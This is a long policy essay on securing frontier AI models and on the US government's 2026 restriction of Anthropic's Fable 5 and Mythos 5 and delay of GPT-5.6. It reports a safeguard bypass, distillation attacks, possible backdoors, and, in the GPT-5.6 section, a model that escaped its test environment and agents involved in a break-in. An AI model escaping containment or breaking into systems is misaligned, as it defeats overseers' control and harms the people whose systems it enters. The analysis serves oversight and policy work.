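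Finally, security has to be tested by trying to break in. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises in which the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems using secret software flaws, physical intrusion and stolen staff credentials. Commercial testers can't imitate a foreign intelligence service nearly as well. Anthropic's more modest framework would require developers to commission regular tests and tell a government agency what kinds of weakness they found, with trials of government-run tests later. Companies would probably accept this more readily, but in the meantime officials would depend on the developer's choice of tester.

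### Limiting outgoing data

A limit on outgoing data works because weights are large. Suppose that they occupy one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes, and that the only link out of the building carries at most 10 gigabytes a day. Copying them takes

1,000 gigabytes ÷ 10 gigabytes a day = 100 days.

An intruder would have to go unnoticed for over three months, by which time the model would be three months out of date. If legitimate traffic used nine-tenths of the allowance, the theft would take 1,000 days.

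The calculation assumes that the thief can't shrink the file. Storing each weight less precisely might cut the file to a quarter of its size, with some loss of quality, and the theft would then take 25 days. If the company kept copies at four sites, each with its own link, a thief who had broken into all of them could take a quarter of the compressed file from each and finish in about six days. The limit doesn't stop someone from carrying the file out on a disk. It also fails if an attacker gains control of the software that enforces it, so RAND's SL4 requires hardware to enforce the limit.

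Serving customers makes a strict output limit harder to maintain. A token of text takes up about four bytes, so 10 gigabytes a day is enough for 2.5 billion tokens. A popular service that sent out a trillion tokens a day would need 4,000 gigabytes, and a thief who could use that link could copy the weights in six hours. This helps explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about output limits. Some thought the limits would be extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought they would fail and severely harm legitimate use. Both groups could be right about different machines, because a strict limit suits a store of unreleased weights, which rarely needs to send out much data, far better than it suits the servers behind a chatbot.

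### What only a government can add

Governments can sometimes intercept a foreign agency's communications and learn which company it plans to attack next. Developers can't do this themselves, even with good locks and good engineers. CSET points out that governments can often pass on useful advice without revealing how they learned it. Companies can in turn share information about attacks on their own systems. CSET suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, could be a single point of contact.

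Some intelligence is too sensitive to share with anyone who lacks a security clearance. Nevo proposes that the government speed up clearances for key staff at AI companies, which would cost little and require no new technology. He also wants it to release some of its technology for detecting tampering with hardware, and to fund research into software that can be mathematically proven free of certain flaws. Private investors have little reason to pay for such research if every competitor can use the results.

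Governments also know how to run secure sites. Versions of Claude run on American networks for secret and top-secret work, where every user has a clearance. According to Anthropic's February report, the most capable of these was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older and weaker model than the company's best at the time. This is good evidence that a government can host a fairly strong model for a small group of vetted users, but we can infer little from it about whether anyone could protect a model that the whole public uses.

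*After Mythos*, a spring 2026 memo by Rosen and Covino, urged the White House to try out a small, highly secure system for running models. It also recommended that the NSA extend its industry partnerships to AI developers to help them detect attacks. Executive Order 14409, which followed in June, included neither proposal. The order makes it US policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but its specific instructions mostly concern the government's own computers and critical infrastructure. Developers may benefit indirectly, because the order created a clearinghouse for software flaws that could help fix programs they use.

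The order does address one risk that the government creates. Officials who test a model before release become another target for thieves, so the order allows them access only with suitable protection against hackers and insiders. Anthropic's framework would put a similar duty on private evaluators. Without such rules, a law requiring more outside testing could make theft easier.

A more ambitious government could make security compulsory. RAND studied the security rules for the nuclear, chemical and health care industries and found that the bodies behind them had concluded that market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. The same is probably true of AI. Nevo points out that a company that spends heavily on security will fall behind competitors that don't, but a common standard would impose similar costs on all of them. Industry and government specialists are already working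 on a standard for the highest level of security. Their group has over 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI companies, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

### Copying a model through its outputs

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, someone collects a model's answers, starting with as little as an ordinary customer account, and trains another model to imitate them.

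According to the analysis of Anthropic's August report, the company counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects about 10,000 transcripts or more and training on them makes a model noticeably better at high-risk tasks in coding, hacking or biology. At 20,000 tokens each, 10,000 transcripts would come to 0.8 gigabytes, less than a tenth of one day's allowance in the example above. A limit that delays the theft of weights for 100 days would therefore hardly slow distillation.

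Anthropic's main defence is to give customers less to imitate. It shows them a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. A smaller model also paraphrases many of the comments that Fable 5 makes between actions. To test these defences, Anthropic trained models on real transcripts. The defences clearly reduced what the models gained in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic called the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them. The experiment is good evidence that models can learn dangerous skills from transcripts, but it doesn't show how much any competitor has copied.

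Hiding the reasoning also leaves government testers with less to check, as in AISI's study of cheating. Developers should give testers the full reasoning even if customers see only a summary.

Anthropic's framework calls for channels through which developers can report attacks to a government agency and to one another, because an attacker blocked by one company can open accounts with another. Executive Order 14409 does not create such channels, although its policy on intellectual property is broad enough to cover distillation. A reporting channel would be fairly cheap, but it could not stop distillation completely, because a model has to give useful answers for anyone to pay for it.

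Preventing distillation may make stealing a model's weights more attractive. Anthropic expects thieves to take more interest in the weights as it checks customers more strictly and closes other routes to its models' abilities. A rival could also learn how to build a better model without stealing one. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to obtain the methods behind AI progress. An engineer could explain some of those methods in a short conversation, which limits on outgoing data would not prevent.

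### Whether the protection is worth its cost

Strict security slows research. People wait for approvals, can't use convenient software and can't easily share what they find. RAND's experts disagreed about how large these burdens would be, and in October 2026 Anthropic still intended to use its prototypes to measure them. Nevo proposes developing the tools now and deciding later whether to use them, which would put little burden on researchers in the meantime. This is sensible as long as someone decides before a theft, because defences adopted afterwards can't recover the stolen weights.

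Secrecy could also concentrate power. If only a dozen people with security clearances can use the strongest model in the world and nobody else is allowed to know what it does, they could misuse it with little fear of discovery. The classified networks that run Claude are already a small example, since Anthropic said in February that it did not monitor how people used the model there.

Good security can limit insiders' power as well. Anthropic's policy recommends that companies protect their models even from their own chief executives, and requiring two people to approve any change makes it harder for one person to alter a model secretly. Governments should therefore keep the weights and the details of the defences secret, but not whether a model has a dangerous ability or how many people can use it. Independent inspectors with security clearances could check the information that stays secret.

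The remaining objection to spending tens of billions of dollars on protecting models is that a thief may gain only a few months, because anyone will soon be able to download something similar. Rosen and Covino put China seven to eight months behind the United States, and CAISI found that an open-weight Chinese model was about four months behind in hacking. But a data centre can protect many models in succession, and a few months may be long enough for hospitals and banks to repair the flaws that a new model can find. The estimates also compare only models that outsiders can test. The leading companies reportedly have much stronger unreleased models, and a thief who took one of those could gain considerably more time. Sabotage remains a danger even if rivals have caught up, because a hospital could still be relying on a model with a hidden backdoor.

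A government could meet much of this objection by protecting some models more than others. Unreleased models should get the strongest protection first, because they are the most valuable to steal and, with the fewest users, the easiest to isolate. Once an open-weight model can do the same things, the developer can go back to ordinary commercial security for keeping its own copy secret, but it would still have to guard against tampering for as long as people relied on the model.

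## Restricting or correcting a model judged dangerous

A developer may guard its weights perfectly and still sell a model that officials consider too dangerous. A test may reveal an alarming ability just before release, or someone may get round the safeguards of a model that millions of people already use. The government then has to decide, often within days, how far to intervene. The United States faced this decision with two companies in June 2026, and its response is the best evidence so far of how such interventions work.

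### From a request to a withdrawal

The more an intervention interferes with a developer's business, the stronger the evidence and legal authority it generally needs.

| Intervention | Evidence | Legal authority | Practical control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | A plausible concern | None | The developer's willingness to agree |
| Conditions on access | Signs that the danger depends on who uses the model | An agreement, or a power to set conditions | A way to check who the users are |
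| Corrective order | A specific fault, and a test of whether the developer has fixed it | A power to require changes | A fix that engineers know how to make |
| Delay | Reason to think that more time would reduce the risk | A power over releases | A model that is not yet public |
| Withdrawal | A serious danger that milder measures would not prevent in time | A power to stop the supply | A developer that still runs every copy |

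Government requests often succeed. In spring 2026 the government asked Anthropic to end a global telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and Anthropic quickly did so, according to a source quoted in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* notes that Anthropic could in theory have refused another White House request about Mythos, because officials had no specific authority to block a model. The company agreed mainly because refusing might worsen its already poor relationship with the White House. A request can have almost no force or be very close to an order, depending on what the company expects to happen if it refuses.

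Placing conditions on access makes sense when a model is useful to defenders but dangerous in the hands of criminals. Anthropic first gave Mythos to 12 partners, and later to about 40 more American software companies, so they could fix their own systems before attackers had a similar model.

A corrective order has to name a problem that engineers can fix. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials in June wanted one model to have safeguards that nobody could bypass. No developer knows how to build such safeguards, so none could comply with an order requiring them. An order to block one known bypass technique is much more realistic.

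Delaying a model's release disrupts fewer people than withdrawing it later, because no customers depend on the model yet, but a delay can still be expensive. In an essay quoted by Willison (2026), Dean Ball argues that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months, a two-week delay uses up about an eighth of it.

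Developers can withdraw a model only while they control it. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that the leading closed models stay on American servers while people around the world use them remotely. Their developers can switch them off in an evening, which is impossible with open-weight models.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic and the Trump administration were on bad terms well before June. In February the president had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company wanted its Pentagon contract to rule out autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Relations improved in April, when Anthropic consulted security agencies about who should have access to Mythos, but soured again over the list of users. The administration approved 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told officials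 that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. According to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before the next model came out.

On June 9 Anthropic released that model to the public as Fable 5, with strong safeguards against hacking, and to a small group of vetted partners as Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and that nobody had objected.

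Two days later Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told officials that its researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to the White House during a call about something else, then spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials.

On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. By the company's account, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States, and warned of civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m.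 it had switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 was back on sale the next day.

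By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The conditions in Lutnick's letter are that Anthropic will look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic separately promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help the testers, and computing power for joint research.

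Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Since almost any security failure could count as a failure to deal with risks, the company can't be sure what would bring the controls back.

### The dispute over the evidence

The government argued that Fable 5 had made a dangerous ability available to the public and that its developer would not act. David Sacks said the bypass gave users the equivalent of a cyber weapon, and that officials had reluctantly imposed the controls after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Digital Today reports that the NSA reviewed Amazon's findings and that the administration judged the evidence sufficient. Senior officials called the controls a last resort, according to Fortune (2026).

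Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the letter gave no specific details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company later tested several other models, including small and old ones, and found that they could do the same things without a bypass. Katie Moussouris, a security executive, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the Amazon report, but Anthropic had chosen to show her the report, so she is not fully independent. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

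The published evidence favours Anthropic's account of what Amazon found, but the government has a stronger argument about what the finding implied. If outsiders had got past some of the safeguards within two days of the launch, others might soon find a much broader way through. Anthropic itself had said that someone would probably find one eventually, but argued that monitoring and several layers of defence would keep the damage small. Whether that is enough depends on how much risk a society should accept, which no law or published policy specified.

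The stated reason also doesn't fit the order well. A weakness in Fable 5's safeguards was no reason to take Mythos 5 away from vetted partners, who had it because it had fewer safeguards. The earlier quarrel over the list of users explains that part better. Withdrawing Mythos 5 also weakened security, because for two weeks the companies that ran critical systems could not use it to find flaws in those systems. The order, read literally, did not stop American criminals from using Fable 5.

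Some critics therefore saw the order as punishment. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, and an official told Axios that no other model had reached Mythos's level. Others blamed Anthropic. The security researcher Peter Girnus says in Kahn (2026), *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

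The government's motives may well have been mixed. Without a published standard, outsiders could not check whether it would have treated a friendlier company the same way.

### The delay to GPT-5.6

OpenAI also faced a restriction on June 26, the day Mythos 5 became partly available again. The company had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but the government asked it to begin with a small group whose names officials knew. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI agreed to this as a short-term step but said that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from defenders as well as everyone else.

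About 20 partners had access to the model while CAISI evaluated it and OpenAI's technical staff answered questions in Washington. OpenAI released the model publicly on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began. Sam Altman told reporters that the approval had involved Lutnick, Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, according to Quartz (2026). He described a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them.

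This procedure was much better than a 90-minute deadline because officials acted before anyone depended on the model, and technical staff had time to talk to each other. The request to OpenAI also weakens the theory that the administration wanted only to hurt Anthropic, though Anthropic received an order rather than a request.

The review still had a large gap. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) identifies GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the new models, as the one that escaped from OpenAI's test environment before its release. OpenAI did not disclose that its agents were involved in the Hugging Face break-in until twelve days after the model went on general sale. Officials had concentrated on what users might do with the model and probably approved it before anyone connected it with the break-in. A government that reviews models before release therefore also needs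 a way to reopen its decisions.

### Speed without a standard

The June order shows that a government can act fast. Fable 5 went offline about a day after Amazon's warning reached the Treasury. Legislators could not have passed a law in that time, and an ordinary regulation would have required months of public comment.

Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* gives the best defence of this haste. If officials believe that foreigners can use a bypass to obtain dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical dispute afterwards, because officials can reverse a mistaken suspension but not an attack on a bank or a hospital. One commentator quoted in Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* adds that export controls were the closest thing the government had to a way of shutting the model down. Even the Center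 for American Progress, a strong critic of the administration, concedes that the action may have been legitimate.

This defence justifies acting on Friday evening much better than it justifies the next two and a half weeks, because officials had time to say what they wanted once the models were offline. Ball argued on June 26, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), that nobody knew what a company had to do to get permission for a broad release, and that the administration did not seem to know either. He had worked for the administration and was about to join OpenAI (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*), so he had an interest in fewer delays. But Anthropic's account of its own return supports his argument, since the company writes that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a bypass. According to Ball, CAISI, which might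 have helped to write one, was under a stop-work order for most of the dispute.

### Licensing in all but name

In a licensing system, a company needs official approval before it may sell its product. Executive Order 14409 disclaims any such requirement, but the Center for American Progress argues that the government created one anyway, through steps that would not have been enough individually. The government set up voluntary testing, made an example of Anthropic, asked OpenAI to hold back a model, and then let OpenAI proceed. After June 12, no developer could safely assume that a government request was voluntary.

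Officials' statements support this reading. One official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the administration. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) also described the controls as effectively creating a licensing regime that could extend to other companies.

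Reddy, in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, explains why companies might take part even without threats. A developer can find out whether its model is covered only by approaching the government. The government also helps choose the trusted partners, and a company that stays away loses its say in that choice. After what happened to Anthropic, Reddy thinks a developer is unlikely to decline and bet that officials won't escalate.

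The leading companies may come to like the arrangement. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that a few large developers and the White House can jointly control who gets the best models, and that nothing in the order limits how long "early" access by trusted partners may last. Smaller competitors, who weren't consulted, would have to seek favour with officials to be included. This is speculative, and OpenAI's public objections suggest that at least one large developer would rather sell to everyone. Still, Altman confirmed in July that he was discussing a possible government stake in OpenAI. A stake would give the government a financial interest in approving OpenAI's models and delaying those of its rivals.

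The Center for American Progress gives another example of possible abuse. Before an election, an administration could secretly make its own party's national committee a trusted partner and exclude the other party's.

"De facto licensing" is a fair description of how the government treated the strongest models that summer. In some ways this was worse for companies than a formal licence, which would come with criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. It also protects the public less reliably, because it depends on whether senior officials are paying attention. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unclear in mid-October even which models the unpublished framework covered.

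### How far export law reaches

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which lets its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export, without a public rule or comment period. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that BIS has regularly sent such letters to stop American firms supplying chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. A letter covering every foreign national was unprecedented.

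The letter relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation allows BIS to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Concern about those services has some factual basis, but it is much harder to see how it applies to ordinary users in countries such as Canada.

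A more basic difficulty is whether using a model counts as an export. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user of Fable 5 sees only its answers, not its weights, design or source code. BIS wrote in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that existing law does not cover it.

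One of Commerce's two reasonable replies is that foreign rivals could copy the model by distillation, so access may amount to a slow release of the technology. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software, where the rules on deemed exports exclude the machine-readable version of a program even though programmers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

The other reply is that some answers are themselves controlled technology, because they contain information needed to develop things like hacking software. Rozenshtein considers this arguable. The argument would support blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify a ban on all access only if Anthropic's filters could not separate those answers from the rest, which was the point in dispute.

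Rozenshtein calls the government's authority plausible, while Charlie Bullock, whom Herrera and Nolan interviewed, says the letter stands on "very shaky legal ground". They disagree less than it seems. Export law probably covers the model's weights, but customers never receive them, so a control on the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be best able to fix the fault.

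Even if the order was valid, export law is a poor tool for withdrawing a product. Americans lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. A company that can check nationality could keep serving Americans under a similar order, so officials worried about criminals at home would need a different legal power.

### Free speech, due process and the courts

The First Amendment may also limit what the government can do, since American courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Ball wants lawyers to go further and argue that creating and using frontier AI is protected expression. He accepts that this might rule out some detailed regulation of models, but thinks it would leave room to regulate the companies. Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, doubts that judges would block the government when national security is at stake.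 He also warns that winning the argument could backfire, because a government that could not control how people use a powerful model would try to prevent anyone from training it.

An order restricting a model's ability to break into computers would be easier to defend than one restricting its political opinions. The Center for American Progress fears that an administration could secretly demand changes to a model's content as a condition of release, which would be a far clearer violation. Using sanctions law instead would not avoid the difficulty, because Congress has barred the president from using those powers to restrict "informational materials".

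The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process normally entitles a company to notice and a hearing before the government deprives it of property. Courts make exceptions for emergencies, such as the seizure of rotten food, if the owner can get a hearing afterwards. They might uphold the 90-minute deadline on that basis. Officials would find it harder to defend a letter that did not explain the danger, since a company can't rebut a claim or fix a fault that nobody has described to it.

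No court has decided any of this. Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to cancel the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's powers under the 2018 Act. The company dropped its case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

Earlier challenges to export licensing also ended without a ruling on the legal question. In 2007 the State Department abandoned its policy of refusing one applicant's licences while an appeal was under way, and the D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed the appeal because there was nothing left to decide. The Second Circuit (2020) left a constitutional challenge undecided after finding that the plaintiff did not need a licence for what he planned to do. The 2018 Act makes review harder still by exempting most decisions made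 under it from the general statute that lets people challenge federal agencies in court. A government can therefore use a doubtful power for a few weeks, obtain the concessions it wants and lift the order before a judge rules, while still being able to threaten to use the power again.

An openly compulsory system would need a statute. Just Security's essay on the "chokepoint state" argues that courts would quickly block a permit requirement with no plausible basis in law, even with a Supreme Court majority sympathetic to the president. Congress could settle whether export controls cover remote access by changing the definition of an export. That would make the next order easier to defend in court, but it wouldn't establish when a model is too dangerous to sell.

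### Safeguards for an emergency power

Few participants in the debate think the government should have no such power. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July.

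One safeguard is to publish the criteria. Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS has identified the technical features that concern it, the agency could add them to an existing holding category of the export control list, where every developer could read them. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google that would score a bypass technique by how much it adds to what people can already do with other tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker would still have to do, and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's account, the June finding would score very low on the first criterion.

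The scale would let engineers and officials use the same terms. But companies benefit from low scores, so the government should decide which score justifies a suspension, and someone independent should do the scoring. Ball similarly proposes that political institutions decide how safe is safe enough and that technical bodies, supervised by the government, work out how to measure safety.

The Center for American Progress wants any power to restrict a model to be temporary, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Disclosure would be the most useful of these in a case like June's. If Lutnick had been required to give written reasons within a day, Anthropic could have started on the right repair at once, and other developers could have looked for the same weakness. The override would be less useful because Congress can't cancel an executive decision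 by a simple vote. It would have to pass a law, which the president could veto, and 18 days is a short time to pass one.

A time limit would probably do more. Officials could suspend a model immediately on their own judgement, but the suspension would lapse after 14 days unless an independent test confirmed the danger and a judge agreed to an extension. Under that rule, the June order would have ended on June 26 or gone before a court with test results to support it. Congress could also let companies claim damages for an unlawful suspension, so that a case could continue after the order was lifted. The damages would have to be modest, or officials might hesitate in a real emergency.

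Congress can't simply hand the decision to an independent commission. The Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided the same week the controls ended, that the president may dismiss the heads of regulatory agencies at will. Mowshowitz thinks this makes it much harder to keep AI regulation out of party politics. Published criteria and judicial review now matter more because the president will be able to fire the official who signs the next order.

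A power to restrict open-weight models would have to apply before publication, when officials have only test results and no evidence of how people will use the model. Officials could easily lift a mistaken delay but could not recall a published model, so there is a case for restricting these models on weaker evidence than would be required for a model that its developer can still switch off.

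## Staff, money and independence

The power to delay or withdraw a model is of little use unless someone in government can test the model quickly and explain the result to the people who decide. In the United States this is mainly CAISI's job. During 2026 CAISI had about $15 million to spend, lost two directors and reportedly received an order to stop publishing its results.

### Three institutions compared

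Britain's AISI is much larger than CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of AISI's. The funding ratios differ because Transformer counts a loan as part of CAISI's budget and the Associated Press doesn't. Both imply that AISI has roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

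AISI also has more public findings than CAISI. Transformer reports that the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found undisclosed vulnerabilities, since its agreements with developers provide for sharing results in confidence, according to a March presentation by NIST (2026).

Neither body can make a company hand over a model. In March CAISI had agreements with three frontier developers. These gave it access to models before and after release and waived the terms of service that normally forbid attempts to break a model's safeguards. AISI relies on similar arrangements with companies including Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.

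The EU AI Office has the legal powers that the other two lack. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from a developer, evaluate its model, require it to restrict or withdraw the model in Europe, and fine it for refusing. The Commission said in 2025 that the Office had more than 125 staff, but many of them work on other things, such as research funding and helping businesses adopt AI. The legal right to evaluate a model is much less useful if the Office has too few people who know how to do it.

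The three also differ in their access to secrets. CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations, while the NSA controls the classified hacking benchmark. CAISI can borrow some expertise through a taskforce it chairs, which includes the NSA and the Department of Energy. AISI works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and its interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The EU has no equivalent of the NSA or GCHQ, so its AI Office depends on member states for such knowledge.

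### How much money CAISI needs

Published figures for CAISI's budget range from $10 million to about $100 million because they measure different things. Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal 2026, as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts its operating budget at $15 million by adding half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years. The loan covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026, so CAISI will have a third less to spend unless Congress or the Commerce Department replaces that money.

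The $100 million figure is an estimate of future need by Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman whose bill would give CAISI a basis in law. The House science committee approved the bill in June, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. Obernolte proposed an amendment to raise the funding to $100 million but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer's sources give another reason, a House rule that stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, in this case $20 million. The bill now permits spending up to that amount, but Congress would have to provide the money separately.

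| Amount per year | What it is |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress's appropriation for 2026 |
| $15 million | The appropriation plus half of the two-year loan |
| $20 million | Funding in Obernolte's bill |
| $26 million | IFP's "limited" CAISI |
| $27 million | The president's budget request for 2027 |
| $84 million | IFP's "equipped" CAISI |
| About $100 million | Obernolte's estimate of what CAISI will need |

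IFP based its proposal on the tasks the administration had given CAISI. The limited version could run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, but would have little capacity to work with industry or other countries. The equipped version could do all of the tasks. It would spend $24.6 million on developing evaluations and standards, $13.7 million on monitoring AI and running the evaluations, $10.2 million on sharing results and working with industry and foreign governments, and $3.5 million on bringing in experts. The rest would go to support staff, overheads, outside contracts and computing.

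IFP's allowance for computing looks low, at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, or about $5.7 million. A thorough test of one model in a single long hacking scenario could cost $3 million, so CAISI could afford only one a year.

The administration could find much of the money without waiting for Congress. NIST has about $1.1 billion for its laboratories' core work, and IFP says NIST's leaders have considerable discretion over roughly 70% of it. An adequately equipped CAISI would cost about a ninth of that discretionary money, though other laboratories would have to give up work to pay for it.

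### How many testers the work would take

The following estimate uses invented but plausible figures. Suppose that 12 covered models appear each year, and that the government tests each one in four risk areas: hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Ten testers spend a month on each area. The work takes

12 models × 4 areas × 10 testers × 1 month = 480 person-months,

which is 40 people working full-time for a year. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000, including overheads, so the 40 would cost $14 million. That is nearly all of CAISI's budget with the loan and well above its budget without it.

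The estimate also assumes that developers release one model a month. If four arrived in the same month, CAISI would need 160 testers to finish within the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows. With only 40, it would not finish the last model until the fourth month. A sensible agency would screen all four quickly and then concentrate on the most worrying ones, but it would sometimes pick the wrong ones.

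Forty is also a minimum because it leaves out managers, retesting and the people who build the tests. If every model had one major update, and testing the update took half as much work as testing the original model, the number would rise to 60. Building tests may take even more people than running them, judging by IFP's budget. IFP expects a finished test to last many years. This seems optimistic for hacking, since AISI's expert-level challenges went from unsolved to mostly solved in about a year.

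### Why the posts are hard to fill

Pay is the obvious obstacle to recruiting staff. Mahmood reports that the ordinary federal pay scale stops at $195,200, or $250,600 with bonuses, while the median software engineer at an AI company earns over $500,000. Recruits from industry may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies. For someone whose employer is about to go public, this could cost far more than the pay cut.

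Some excellent people accept these terms. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, became CAISI's head of AI safety, and Transformer says CAISI is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. A small team may manage with people who have an unusual sense of mission, but it is harder to fill 40 or 100 posts that way.

Even a willing candidate may have to wait for a slow hiring process and then for a security clearance. Without the clearance, a tester can't see the NSA's benchmark or join classified work on foreign attackers.

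The treatment of CAISI's leaders probably discourages applicants too. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director, partly because of its hostility towards Anthropic, according to Transformer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of NIST took over temporarily. CAISI still had no permanent director in November. The people who know most about frontier models have usually worked for a frontier developer, so an administration that distrusts former employees of one leading company rules out many of the best candidates.

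CAISI would still depend on developers for access even if it paid its staff more. After an embarrassing test result, a company can give testers less time or an older version of a model. Testers who hope to return to industry may also hesitate to upset a future employer.

### Special hiring rules

Agencies can already skip many of the usual procedures when hiring AI specialists, under an authority that runs until 2028. This speeds up selection but doesn't attract more candidates. Mahmood proposes letting each agency hire up to 20 AI experts outside the normal pay range. That would help CAISI a good deal but fill only half of the 40 posts.

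Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wants experts to join the government for "tours of duty". The government's Tech Force, which recruits technologists for one or two years, received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. But a tester hired for such a short term may leave soon after learning the job. Mahmood also suggests a reserve of people who would work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep their private jobs. Reservists from AI companies would know the latest methods, but they shouldn't test their employer's models or a competitor's, which rules out most of the important models.

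### Outside organisations and automated testing

Federally funded research centres already have staff with security clearances, so they could supply testers sooner. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using the centres to check the NSA's benchmark, but accepts that an extra assessor adds time and cost. The delay would be a bigger problem if the centres ran the tests themselves, because they would have to fit the work into a 30-day window alongside their existing contracts.

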